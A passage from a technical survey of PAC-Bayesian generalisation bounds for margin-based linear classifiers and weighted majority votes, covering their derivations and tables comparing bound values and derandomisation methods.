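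Langford and Shawe-Taylor expected a single natural theorem to do well in both situations. They also called for lower bounds to show how much room for improvement remained.

### McAllester's explicit formula

The 2002 theorems leave ε for the learner to choose, and the best choice depends on m, γ and R_γ(w). This made it hard to compare them with earlier margin bounds, which were explicit formulas. McAllester (2003), in *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds*, solved the optimisation problem explicitly and showed that the PAC-Bayesian bounds were significantly tighter. For m ≥ 4, as Biggs and Guedj restate it, his bound is

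R(h_w) ≤ R_γ(w) + 8/(γ²m) + 2√( 2 [ R_γ(w)/(γ²m) + 4/(γ⁴m²) ] ln(γ²m/4) ) + a term of order √( (ln m + ln(1/δ))/m ).

As with the kl bound, the main part of the added risk shrinks roughly like 1/√m when R_γ(w) is well above zero, and roughly like 1/m as it approaches zero.

The final term weakens the result because it stays at order √(ln m/m) even when there are no margin errors. With 10,000 examples, γ = 0.25, δ = 0.05 and no margin errors, the explicit terms add up to 0.033, while √((ln m + ln(1/δ))/m) is 0.035 before it is multiplied by its constant. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, point out that this term dominates unless γ is smaller than about (ln m/m)^(1/4), which is 0.17 for 10,000 examples.

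### The rate from 1999 to 2025

In 1999, Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor, working outside the PAC-Bayesian tradition, proved a bound of order (ln m)²/(γ²m) for classifiers without margin errors. With margin errors, their bound was R_γ(w) plus the square root of that quantity. Both bounds also have a term for δ. Their proof used the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way with a given margin. For unit weight vectors and feature vectors, this dimension is at most 1/γ², regardless of the number of features.

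In 2002, Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson removed the logarithms from the version with margin errors, reducing the added risk to order 1/(γ√m). They used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. If σ_1, …, σ_m are independent random signs, the best fit that a unit vector w can achieve is

max over w of (1/m) Σ σ_i (w·x_i) = ‖Σ σ_i x_i‖/m.

This length averages at most 1/√m, because the feature vectors have length at most 1 and the products between different examples average to zero. To connect this to margins, the proof replaces the count of margin errors with a loss that falls linearly from 1 at margin zero to 0 at margin γ. The slope of this loss, 1/γ, multiplies the complexity.

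Grønlund and colleagues improved the bound again in 2020. Write A for ln m/(γ²m) + ln(1/δ)/m. They proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all w and γ,

R(h_w) ≤ R_γ(w) + c( √(R_γ(w) A) + A ),

where c is a constant that does not depend on the problem. This is a factor of ln m better than the 1999 bound when there are no margin errors, and it doesn't have McAllester's extra term. It also improves on the Rademacher bound if R_γ(w) is below about 1/ln m, which is 11 per cent for 10,000 examples.

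Their proof uses random projection and a union bound. It multiplies w and every x by the same random Gaussian matrix, which maps them to vectors with k components. The probability that this changes w·x by more than γ/2 falls exponentially in γ²k. The proof then randomly rounds the projected w to a grid point. The number of relevant grid points is exponential in k, so a union bound over them adds a multiple of k to the numerator of the bound. With k of order (ln m)/γ², the projection and rounding rarely change w·x enough to matter, and the numerator is of order (ln m)/γ² regardless of the original number of features.

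Biggs and Guedj obtained a bound of the same order in 2021 with a much shorter PAC-Bayesian proof. Their random weight vectors come from N((θ/γ)w, I), with θ² = 8 ln m. The noise in a score exceeds θ/2 with probability at most e^(−θ²/8) = 1/m, and the divergence from N(0, I) is θ²/(2γ²), or 4(ln m)/γ². The Gaussian noise thus replaces the projection and rounding, and the divergence replaces the logarithm of the number of grid points. For m ≥ 8, this gives

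kl( R_γ(w) + 1/m, R(h_w) − 1/m ) ≤ [ 4(ln m)/γ² + ½ ln m + ln(2/δ) ] / m.

The bound holds for all γ at once, so the learner can try every margin that occurs in the training set and keep the smallest bound. Biggs and Guedj note that allowing a few margin errors often gives a smaller bound than using the smallest training margin, which a single outlier can make close to zero.

Grønlund and colleagues also supplied the lower bounds that had been missing since 2002. They constructed data distributions for which, with constant probability, some w has a true risk that exceeds R_γ(w) by at least a constant times

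√( R_γ(w) ln(1/R_γ(w)) / (γ²m) ) + ln m/(γ²m),

provided that γ is not too small. Without margin errors, this matches their upper bound up to a constant, so no margin bound can remove the remaining logarithm in that case.

This result shows only that some w with a good margin generalises badly, and a learning algorithm might avoid that w. A second theorem shows that, for any algorithm and any τ up to 0.49, there is a distribution for which the following holds with probability at least 1/100. Some w has at most a fraction τ of margin errors, but the algorithm returns a classifier whose true risk is at least τ + c(1/(γ²m) + √(τ/(γ²m))), where c is a positive constant. A better algorithm could therefore improve on the worst-case guarantee by at most logarithmic factors.

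With margin errors, a gap of √(ln m / ln(e/R_γ(w))) remained between the upper and lower bounds. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed it. They proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every w and every γ between 1/√m and 1,

R(h_w) ≤ R_γ(w) + c[ √( R_γ(w) ( ln(e/R_γ(w))/(γ²m) + ln(e/δ)/m ) ) + ln(eγ²m)/(γ²m) + ln(e/δ)/m ].

This matches the lower bound up to constants for every combination of margin, margin errors and sample size, and its dependence on δ is also the best possible.

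Their proof keeps the random projection, the grid and the union bound, but chooses a smaller k, of order ln(e/R_γ(w))/γ². With so few dimensions, the projection and rounding change a noticeable fraction of the predictions. The earlier proof added this entire fraction to the bound. Larsen and Schalburg observed that the changes affect training examples and new examples in nearly the same way, so they mostly cancel when we compare training and true risk. After a preliminary step that gives all feature vectors the same length, the probability of a change depends only on the margin y(w·x), so Larsen and Schalburg could bound the remaining difference with Rademacher complexity.

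### Optimal rates and useful numbers

Larsen and Schalburg prove that a suitable constant c exists but do not give its value, so a learner can't compute the bound. With 10,000 examples, γ = 0.25, δ = 0.05 and no margin errors, the bound is 0.012c, which is 0.06 if c is 5 and vacuous if c is 100. The gap they closed was also small at this sample size. With 20 per cent margin errors, it was a factor of 1.9, and they accept that one might call the improvement small in magnitude.

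The table below gives bounds on R(h_w) for the same m, γ and δ. The Rademacher row uses the explicit constants from *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction* (Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari).

| Bound | Proof | No margin errors | 20% margin errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langford and Shawe-Taylor, second theorem | PAC-Bayesian | 0.038 | 0.315 |
| Kakade and colleagues | Rademacher complexity | 0.184 | 0.384 |
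| Biggs and Guedj | PAC-Bayesian | 0.059 | 0.359 |
| Larsen and Schalburg | Projection, union bound and Rademacher complexity | 0.012c | 0.2 + 0.043c |

The oldest bound in the table gives the smallest computable number in both columns. With 20 per cent margin errors, the 2025 bound would improve on it only if c were below about 2.7. The 2002 theorem gives a smaller number than the 2021 one because it uses the exact Gaussian tail instead of an exponential upper bound on it, and lets the learner choose an ε larger than 1/m. The Rademacher bound has a better rate than either when the fraction of margin errors stays fixed, but with 10,000 examples its larger constants outweigh this advantage. In his 2007 lecture, Langford said VC and Rademacher bounds are often much looser than the PAC-Bayesian bound.

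With the constants that Biggs and Guedj quote for it, the 1999 bound needs about 600,000 examples to fall below 1 for a classifier with γ = 0.25 and no margin errors. Doubling the approximate formula of Langford and Shawe-Taylor gives a bound that falls below 1 at about 170 examples. The rates differ by a factor of (ln m)², which is less than 200 even at 600,000 examples, so much of the difference in sample size comes from the constants.

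## From the random classifier to the majority vote and a fixed rule

Margin bounds are one way to turn a guarantee for the Gibbs classifier into one for a fixed rule. Most of the more general ways start with the majority vote. Researchers developed most of these results for votes over decision trees and other simple classifiers, called voters, but they also cover linear classifiers, because the majority vote under a Gaussian posterior centred at w is h_w.

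For an example (x, y), let W be the share of Q's weight on voters that misclassify it. The average of W over new examples is the Gibbs risk R(Q). Counting ties as errors, the majority vote is wrong only when W ≥ 1/2.

### Doubling the Gibbs risk

When the vote errs, 2W is at least 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. The average of 2W is therefore at least the vote's risk:

R(vote) ≤ 2R(Q).

The two sides are equal if W is 1/2 on the examples that the vote gets wrong and 0 on the others. In most other cases the bound is loose. Suppose three equally weighted voters are each wrong on a different third of the inputs. Then W = 1/3 on every input, so the Gibbs risk is 1/3 and the bound is 2/3. But two of the three voters are always right, so the vote never errs.

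This matters most for methods that combine many weak voters. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *A PAC-Bayes Risk Bound for General Loss Functions* that SVMs have a low Gibbs risk, but that bagging and boosting produce votes whose Gibbs risk is normally close to 1/2. Doubling that risk gives an upper bound close to 1 on the vote's own risk, however accurate the vote is.

### Bounds from pairs of voters

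The Gibbs risk is the average of W, so it does not reflect whether the voters err on the same examples. Pairs of voters do. If we draw two voters independently from Q, they both err on an example with probability W², and they disagree with probability 2W(1 − W). Let the joint error e and the disagreement d be the averages of these two probabilities over new examples. Since W = W² + W(1 − W),

R(Q) = e + d/2.

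For a given Gibbs risk, more disagreement therefore means fewer joint errors. In the example with three voters, e is 1/9 and d is 4/9.

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, bounded the vote's risk with the joint error, which they call the tandem loss. If W ≥ 1/2, then 4W² ≥ 1, so

R(vote) ≤ 4e.

In the example this is 4/9, better than 2/3 but still far from 0.

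The C-bound, which Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses the mean and the variance of the vote's margin M = 1 − 2W. This is the weight on the correct label minus the weight on the wrong one, and the vote errs only if M ≤ 0. The mean of M is 1 − 2R(Q), and the mean of M² is 1 − 2d. For any a > 0, M ≤ 0 implies (a − M)² ≥ a², so

R(vote) ≤ E[(a − M)²]/a² = 1 − 2E[M]/a + E[M²]/a².

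If the mean margin is positive, which requires R(Q) < 1/2, the best choice is a = E[M²]/E[M]. Substituting it gives the C-bound:

R(vote) ≤ 1 − (E[M])²/E[M²] = 1 − (1 − 2R(Q))²/(1 − 2d).

The right-hand side also equals the variance of M divided by the mean of M². In the example, M is 1/3 on every input, so its variance and the bound are both 0.

With a = 1, (a − M)² is 4W², and the same derivation gives the tandem bound. The C-bound is therefore never larger than the tandem bound. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* compares both with doubling. If the voters disagree more often than they err (d > R(Q)), the C-bound is the smallest of the three and doubling is the largest. If they disagree less often than they err (d < R(Q)), doubling is the smallest and the tandem bound is the largest.

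Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021) combined the advantages of the two pair bounds in a version based on the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality. Instead of substituting the best a, they keep a free parameter μ = (1 − a)/2:

R(vote) ≤ E[(W − μ)²]/(1/2 − μ)², for any μ < 1/2.

Setting μ = 0 gives the tandem bound, and the best μ gives the C-bound. The C-bound is a ratio of two unknown quantities, so it is awkward to estimate and minimise. For a fixed μ, the only unknown is the average in the numerator, so a learner can improve Q and μ in turn.

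### The cost of estimating them

A learner has to estimate e, d and R(Q) from the training set. A pair of voters is a draw from the product distribution Q², and we can compare this with a prior P² that also draws two voters independently. The logarithm of the density ratio is then a sum of two terms with the same mean, so

KL(Q²‖P²) = 2KL(Q‖P).

Whether both voters err is a 0–1 loss for the pair. With e_S for the joint error on the training set, the kl bound becomes

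kl(e_S, e) ≤ ( 2KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ) ) / m.

The C-bound requires an upper bound on R(Q), with the usual penalty KL(Q‖P), and a lower bound on the disagreement d, with a penalty of 2KL(Q‖P), each computed with δ/2 in place of δ. The disagreement does not depend on the labels, so a learner can also estimate it from unlabelled data. Germain and colleagues used this property in their work on domain adaptation.

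In the Chebyshev–Cantelli version, each voter scores 1 − μ if it errs and −μ if it does not, and the loss of a pair is the product of its two scores. The average loss is E[(W − μ)²]. If μ is between 0 and 1/2, the losses lie in an interval of length 1 − μ, so the kl bound applies after rescaling, again with a penalty of 2KL(Q‖P). Wu and colleagues used a different inequality that accounts for the variance of this loss.

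The table shows the result for the three voters with δ = 0.05 and a prior that is also uniform over them, which makes the divergence 0.

| Bound on the vote's risk | True averages known | m = 1000 | m = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the Gibbs risk | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.679 |
| Tandem | 0.444 | 0.604 | 0.461 |
| C-bound | 0 | 0.798 | 0.179 |
| Chebyshev–Cantelli, μ = 0.3 | 0.028 | 0.985 | 0.136 |

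With 1000 examples the C-bound is worse than doubling, although its ideal value is 0. The true mean square of the margin is 0.11, but we can only conclude from the data that it is at most 0.23, and the bound is very sensitive to this number. The Chebyshev–Cantelli bound with μ = 0.3 divides by (0.2)², which multiplies any estimation error by 25. A smaller μ is better for this sample size, but even μ = 0.1 gives 0.596, which is barely better than the tandem bound.

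Experiments on real data show the same difficulty. In *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, Leblanc and Germain (2025) trained votes over decision stumps, which compare a single feature with a threshold, on seven binary datasets, using a separate vote to minimise each bound. The C-bound was larger than the doubled Gibbs bound on all seven, for example 74.5 per cent against 46.9 on the Adult income dataset. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* reports that the tandem bound was larger than the doubled bound on all nine binary datasets, but smaller on three of six multiclass datasets, where the voters were the trees of random forests. Such trees are accurate but make different mistakes, which favours pair bounds.

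The C-bound has been more useful for choosing a vote than for certifying one. It does not change if we multiply every margin by the same positive number, so a learner can fix the mean margin and minimise the mean squared margin. Roy, Laviolette and Marchand (2011) turned this into a quadratic programme called MinCq. Their set of voters includes the opposite of each voter, and every such pair has the same fixed total weight. Shifting weight within the pairs can still reproduce the predictions of any weighted vote. The restriction also allowed them to prove a guarantee without a KL term.

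### Pairs of linear classifiers

For a Gaussian posterior N(w, I), an example with normalised margin γ has W = G(‖w‖γ). The joint error and the disagreement are therefore

e = the average of G(‖w‖γ)²,

d = the average of 2G(‖w‖γ)(1 − G(‖w‖γ)),

and the penalty 2KL(Q‖P) is ‖w‖² when the prior is centred at the origin.

In the earlier case of 1000 examples with margins of 0.2, the kl bound on the Gibbs risk was 0.103 at ‖w‖ = 12, and doubling it bounds the true risk of h_w by 0.206. The tandem bound is worse here, with a minimum of 0.30 at ‖w‖ ≈ 6.5. When the training errors are negligible, doubling the Gibbs bound multiplies the divergence by 2, while the tandem bound multiplies it by 8, a factor of 2 from using pairs and a factor of 4 from the inequality. A shorter w makes up for only part of this difference.

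The C-bound behaves differently for short weight vectors. As ‖w‖ goes to 0, 1 − 2G(‖w‖γ) becomes proportional to γ, and the bound approaches

1 − (E[γ])²/E[γ²],

where the averages are over new examples. The divergence goes to 0 at the same time, so this looks like a guarantee without a price. But 1 − 2R(Q) and 1 − 2d also go to 0, and the errors in estimating them do not.

### Drawing more than two voters

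A larger number of voters represents the vote more accurately. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo, in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers* (2001), drew N voters from Q and compared their average prediction with the prediction of the whole vote. If the vote's margin on an example exceeds θ, the margin of the N voters is θ/2 or less with probability at most e^(−Nθ²/8), by Hoeffding's inequality. The comparison of γ and γ/2 in the previous section rests on the same idea. The N voters cost N times the divergence, and the result is

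R(vote) ≤ (fraction of training examples with M ≤ θ) + 2e^(−Nθ²/8) + √( (N KL(Q‖P) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + 3 ln(N + 1) + 2) / (2m − 1) ).

The learner may choose N and θ after seeing the data.

In the example with three voters and 1000 examples, this bound is 0.125 for θ just below 1/3 and N around 600. That is much better than any of the pair bounds, but only because the divergence is 0 and extra voters add almost nothing to the bound. If the learner selects the three voters from a list of 60 with a uniform prior, the divergence is ln 20, or about 3, and the bound rises to 0.68, slightly worse than the tandem bound of 0.67.

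An earlier margin bound for votes, by Robert Schapire and colleagues (1998), had the logarithm of the number of available voters in place of the divergence, so it did not favor spreading the weight. Langford and colleagues illustrated the difference with 10,000 binary features, each of which independently agrees with the label with probability 0.75, so a uniform vote is best. With few training examples, AdaBoost put all its weight on one feature that happened to be right every time, while a Gibbs posterior kept the divergence low.

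The binomial bound, which John Shawe-Taylor and David Hardoon published in 2009, drops the threshold θ. If W ≥ 1/2, the probability that at least half of N drawn voters err is at least 1/2, so the vote's risk is at most twice the average of this probability. When W = 1/3, twice the probability is 0.52 for N = 3 and about 0.001 for N = 100. The penalty is again N KL(Q‖P).

### Exponential and other losses

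Germain, Lacasse and colleagues combined draws of every size in one bound. They considered any loss that we can write as a power series around W = 1/2:

ζ = 1/2 + (1/2) Σ g_k (2W − 1)^k, for k = 1, 2, …

If voters output +1 or −1, then 2W − 1 is the average of −y h(x) over voters h drawn from Q. Its k-th power is the average of (−y)^k h_1(x)⋯h_k(x) over k independent draws. The product of k predictions is also +1 or −1, so it is the prediction of another classifier. The loss is therefore a rescaled Gibbs risk for a procedure that draws k with probability proportional to |g_k|, then draws k voters and multiplies their predictions.

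Let c be the sum of the |g_k|, let k̄ be the average number of voters drawn, and write ζ(Q) and ζ_S(Q) for the average loss on new examples and on the training set. The kl bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

kl( 1/2 + (ζ_S(Q) − 1/2)/c, 1/2 + (ζ(Q) − 1/2)/c ) ≤ ( k̄ KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ) ) / m.

When we solve this for ζ(Q), c multiplies any looseness, so the result is useful only if c is small.

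For the exponential loss (1/2)e^(β(2W − 1)), which AdaBoost uses, c = e^β − 1 and k̄ = β/(1 − e^−β). The vote's risk is at most twice the average loss, which is e^(−β/3) with the three voters. Raising β from ln 2 to 4 lowers this bound from 0.79 to 0.26 but raises c from 1 to 54.

The sigmoid loss 1/2 + (1/2)tanh(β(2W − 1)) is closer to the 0–1 loss. It has c = tan β and k̄ = β/(sin β cos β). Because its series converges only for β < π/2, twice this loss stays above 0.52 in the example, even with unlimited data. The theorem also covers the logistic loss, but the researchers worked out and tested only the exponential and sigmoid losses. It covers the squared loss 2W² as well, with c = 3, and twice that loss is 4W², the quantity in the tandem bound.

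In experiments with AdaBoost on decision stumps, Germain and colleagues found that the Gibbs risk rose with each round of boosting, while the variance of W fell sharply and the vote's test error generally decreased. Their bound on the exponential loss, computed on the training set, ran almost parallel to the loss on the test set, so it tracked the effect of further boosting, unlike the Gibbs risk. The bound was still a loose limit on the error rate because it was tight only for small β, where the exponential loss is far above the vote's risk.

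### An exact relation for any fixed classifier

The bounds so far apply only to the vote. Leblanc and Germain start from an identity that holds for any fixed classifier h. Let u be the Gibbs risk on the examples that h classifies correctly, and v the Gibbs risk on those it misclassifies. Then R(Q) = v R(h) + u(1 − R(h)), and if u and v differ,

R(h) = (R(Q) − u)/(v − u).

For the majority vote, u is at least 0, and v is at least 1/2 because at least half the weight is wrong whenever the vote is wrong. Substituting these values gives the bound 2R(Q), so the factor of two is the worst case. Larger lower limits on u or v give a better bound.

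If h does not depend on the data, the learner can estimate u and v with separate PAC-Bayesian bounds for the examples that h gets right and wrong. For a vote chosen after seeing the data, Leblanc and Germain derive limits on u and v that hold with certainty. With three equal weights, the wrong side cannot have exactly half the weight, so it has at least 2/3 whenever the vote is wrong. Therefore v ≥ 2/3, which lowers the bound on the vote's risk from 2/3 to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2.

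In general, the smallest possible winning share comes from splitting the weights into two groups whose sums are as equal as possible. This is the partition problem, which is NP-complete but often manageable in practice. The researchers solve it with an integer programme. They derive partition bounds for single voters drawn with probabilities equal to their weights, for weight vectors drawn from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over non-negative weights that add up to 1), and for Gaussian weights when there are two classes.

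When there are many voters with varied weights, they can be split into two groups of almost equal total weight, and the bound is hardly better than the factor-of-two bound. After training, Leblanc and Germain therefore set small weights to zero and increase large ones for as long as this lowers the bound. Their certificates were at least as good as those of every competing method on 12 datasets, and in several cases about half the next best. On Adult, the partition bound was 23.2 per cent, compared with 46.9 per cent for the factor-of-two bound.

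The new method's votes were often less accurate. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the partition bound was 23.6 per cent for a vote with a test error of 22.6 per cent. The vote trained with the doubled bound had a slightly worse certificate, 26.9 per cent, but a test error of 8.0 per cent. Most users would prefer the second vote. But on five of the 12 datasets, the new method's test error was within one standard deviation of the best.

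The method offers less for ordinary linear classifiers. With Gaussian weights, the partition argument requires voters that output +1 or −1, so that the number of possible scores is finite. If the features are real numbers, an example can lie arbitrarily close to the hyperplane, and the best guaranteed bound is v ≥ 1/2. Even with ±1 voters, the Gaussian version gave the largest of the three partition bounds on five of the seven binary datasets.

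### Drawing one vote and keeping it

Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues (2021) applied the theorem to whole majority votes instead of individual voters. Their posterior is a Dirichlet distribution over weight vectors, and each draw from it defines a majority vote. The kl bound then limits the average risk of these votes directly, without a factor of two. For two classes, there is an exact formula for the probability that a randomly drawn vote errs on an example, so a learner can minimise the bound. The predictor is still random, because it draws a new vote for each input.

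*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, from September 2026, removes this randomness by drawing one weight vector and keeping it. Disintegrated bounds of this kind go back to Catoni's monograph and to work by Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret in 2007. They guarantee the risk of a single classifier h drawn from Q, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw:

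kl(R_S(h), R(h)) ≤ ( ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

The proof is even shorter than that of the ordinary kl bound. Consider the quantity

exp(m kl(R_S(h), R(h))) · P(h)/Q(h).

Averaging it over h drawn from Q cancels Q(h) and leaves an average over the prior. The mean of this average over training sets is at most 2√m, so by Markov's inequality, the average exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

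This bound replaces the divergence with the log-ratio ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for the drawn classifier h. The average of this log-ratio under Q is the divergence. The guarantee is weaker in that it covers a single draw from the posterior that a fixed procedure outputs, whereas the ordinary theorem covers all posteriors at once. A learner that draws repeatedly and keeps the vote with the smallest bound loses the guarantee unless it corrects for the number of draws. A second version replaces the log-ratio with a Rényi divergence between Q and P, which does not depend on the draw. This version is easier to optimise but gave larger bounds on every binary dataset in the experiments.

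The table shows bounds in per cent, averaged over ten runs with decision stumps, with the test error in brackets. Each column uses votes trained to minimise that column's bound.

| Dataset | Twice Gibbs | Tandem | Binomial, N = 100 | Average over drawn votes | One drawn vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 12.3 (4.6) | 21.0 (4.6) | 11.4 (1.1) | 4.7 (1.3) | 6.0 (1.9) |
| CodRNA | 49.5 (23.5) | 60.6 (22.9) | 36.2 (12.4) | 15.9 (12.8) | 18.2 (14.7) |
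| Adult | 46.9 (22.1) | 53.3 (17.0) | 41.0 (16.2) | 24.8 (22.3) | 26.8 (24.1) |
| Haberman | 75.7 (25.5) | 110.6 (24.4) | 80.4 (26.5) | 42.2 (26.7) | 51.5 (26.8) |

Fixing the vote raises the bound by only one to three percentage points on the first three datasets. The increase is larger on Haberman, which has just 306 examples. The bounds in the last two columns are far below those that start from single voters.

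Some of the certified classifiers are poor. On Adult, the single drawn vote had a test error of 24.07 per cent in every run. About 24 per cent of the people in that dataset belong to the smaller class, so giving everyone the larger class's label would do as well. The binomial bound led to a vote with a much worse certificate but a test error of only 16.2 per cent.

For more than two classes, the method learns the voters from the data. It splits the training set in half, learns a forest on each half, and uses the other half to weight that forest's trees and compute the bound. This bound limits the average risk of two drawn votes, not the risk of either one.

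The same theorem applies to Gaussian linear classifiers. For a draw v = w + z, the log-ratio is ‖w‖²/2 + z·w, which has standard deviation ‖w‖. In the case with margins of 0.2 and ‖w‖ = 12, the log-ratio is typically between 60 and 84. If h_v has a training risk of 0.008 and a log-ratio of 84, its true risk is at most 0.114, compared with the bound of 0.206 that doubling gives for h_w. But the guarantee is for the randomly perturbed classifier h_v, and a user would normally want to deploy h_w.

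### Smooth losses and the Jensen gap

If the loss is convex in the weights, any PAC-Bayesian bound on the average loss under the posterior also holds for h_w, the classifier at the posterior's mean, because by Jensen's inequality the loss at the mean is at most the average loss. This applies to the hinge loss but not to the 0–1 loss, which is not convex. Even for convex losses, the bound can stay loose however large the sample is, because it uses the training loss of the Gibbs classifier, which can remain higher than that of h_w.

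Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace convexity with smoothness. They define the Jensen gap of an example as the loss at the posterior's mean minus the average loss under the posterior. The true loss of h_w equals the true loss of the Gibbs classifier plus the average Jensen gap on new examples, and the same holds for the training loss, with the average taken over the training set. The difference between true and training loss for h_w is therefore the same difference for the Gibbs classifier, plus the average Jensen gap on new examples minus the average on the training set. This added term shrinks as the sample grows, even if the Jensen gaps themselves do not.

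For a linear classifier with posterior N(w, σ²I), the noise in the score w·x has mean 0 and variance σ²‖x‖². If the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most β, a second-order expansion shows that the Jensen gap is at most βσ²‖x‖²/2 in absolute value. The researchers then use Rademacher complexity to bound the difference between the averages for all w at once. Suppose ‖x‖ ≤ 1, the loss lies between 0 and A, and the learner fixes σ and a maximum length B for w in advance. With L for the true loss and L_S for the training loss, their theorem for a single score gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all w with ‖w‖ ≤ B,

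L(h_w) ≤ L_S(h_w) + 2√2 βBσ/√m + 4βσ²√(2 ln(8/δ)/m) + A√( (‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ).

The two middle terms come from derandomisation, and the last is the usual PAC-Bayesian penalty. A smaller σ reduces the first middle term but increases the second. For the bound to limit the error rate, the loss must be at least 1 whenever h_w misclassifies an example, as it is with the sigmoid loss 2/(1 + e^(y(w·x))). This loss changes gradually with w, unlike a count of margin errors, so gradient descent can minimise the loss term in the bound.

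The bound is fairly loose for linear classifiers with large margins. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05, feature vectors of length 1 and all margins equal to 0.25, the best σ and B give an upper bound of about 0.31 on the true risk of h_w. In the same setting, the margin theorem of 2002 gives 0.038 and the Rademacher margin bound gives 0.184.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared their result with a Rademacher bound for the same smooth loss and linear classifiers. With a multiclass sigmoid loss, their bound was tighter when the maximum length B was moderate and about equal when it was large. For linear classifiers trained on MNIST, the kl version of their bound was tighter at every length they tested.

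## Learning a linear classifier by minimising its bound

The PAC-Bayesian bounds for Gaussian posteriors hold for all weight vectors simultaneously. A learner can therefore search for the w with the smallest bound, instead of training a classifier by some other method and computing its bound afterwards. Catoni's bound gives the simplest objective. For fixed C, it depends on the posterior only through C·m·R_S(Q) + KL(Q‖P). With the prior N(w_p, I) and the posterior N(w, I), this is

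F(w) = C Σ G( y_i(w·x_i)/‖x_i‖ ) + ‖w − w_p‖²/2,

where the sum runs over the m training examples and G is the Gaussian tail probability. In 2009 Germain and colleagues built learning algorithms from this objective and from the kl bound, and compared them with the SVM and AdaBoost.

### The SVM's penalty with a different loss

The soft-margin SVM minimises

C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i)) + ‖w‖²/2.

When w_p = 0, the two objectives have the same second term. The SVM penalises ‖w‖² because an example with y(w·x) = 1 lies at distance 1/‖w‖ from the hyperplane, so a shorter w means a larger margin. In Catoni's bound, the term is the divergence of the posterior from the prior.

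The first term of F(w) divides each feature vector by its length, whereas the SVM's first term uses the vectors as given unless the user scales them beforehand. F(w) also uses G, which statisticians call the probit loss, instead of the hinge loss. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) makes the same comparison and adds that in practice one predicts with h_w, the classifier at the posterior's mean.

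The table compares the two losses for an example with ‖x‖ = 1, where a = y(w·x). The slope measures how much the example changes w in a step of gradient descent.

| a | Hinge loss | Slope | Probit loss G(a) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 6 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0000015 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.242 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.054 |

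An outlier or a wrongly labelled example can add at most C to F(w), however far it lies on the wrong side of the hyperplane. In the SVM, its loss grows without limit, and its influence on w does not weaken with distance. AdaBoost is even more sensitive, because its exponential loss at a = −5 is 148. Germain and colleagues point out that AdaBoost therefore never returns a w that puts a training example far on the wrong side, and they expected their algorithms to choose quite different weight vectors.

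They describe the SVM's objective as a convex relaxation of F(w). This is loose, since the hinge loss is smaller than G(a) when a is above about 0.78. An SVM's objective value is therefore not necessarily an upper limit on F(w), and a guarantee for an SVM requires computing the bound separately.

### Local minima and computing time

The bounded loss is almost flat for an example far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so gradient descent may never reach a w that classifies it correctly, even if one exists.

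Suppose that there are 30 training examples and that yx takes only three values, which are unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other and occur 11, 10 and 9 times. The three vectors sum to zero, so every linear classifier misclassifies at least one group or leaves it on the hyperplane. With C = 5 and w_p = 0, F has a local minimum for each choice of the group to misclassify, with values of about 65, 60 and 55 for the groups of 11, 10 and 9. Gradient descent that starts near the highest of these minima stays there and returns a classifier with 11 errors, although another classifier makes only 9. On the same data and with the same C, the SVM's objective has a single minimum, and the resulting classifier misclassifies only the smallest group.

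F is especially likely to have local minima when C is large, so Germain and colleagues minimised it from 10 random starting points for C up to 10 and from 100 for larger values. These repeated runs made their method slower than the SVM and AdaBoost.

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers*, removed the need for restarts by making the loss convex. They kept G(a) for positive a and replaced it with its tangent line at zero, 1/2 − a/√(2π), for negative a. The new loss is never below G, so the new objective is an upper bound on F. In extensive experiments, they found that minimising it gave equivalent accuracy in a fraction of the running time. But the new loss is unbounded, and an example at a = −5 has a loss of 2.5 instead of 1. The equivalent accuracy suggests that limiting the influence of outliers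 had brought little benefit on the data they tried.

The same paper extends the objective to domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled examples from one distribution but only unlabelled examples from the distribution it will be applied to. The extended objective adds a third term, the difference between the two samples in how often pairs of classifiers drawn from Q disagree.

### Minimising the kl bound directly

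Minimising F leaves open which C to use, and each candidate value needs its own minimisation. The kl bound has no such constant. Write q for the training risk R_S(Q) of the Gibbs classifier. The objective is then the number B > q that satisfies

kl(q, B) = ( ‖w − w_p‖²/2 + ln(ξ(m)/δ) ) / m.

We can find the gradient of B by differentiating both sides of this equation with respect to w and solving for the change in B. With a_i for y_i(w·x_i)/‖x_i‖ and G′ for the derivative of G, the result is

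gradient of B = [ B(1 − B) / (m(B − q)) ] × [ w − w_p + C_w Σ G′(a_i) y_i x_i/‖x_i‖ ],

C_w = ln( B(1 − q) / (q(1 − B)) ).

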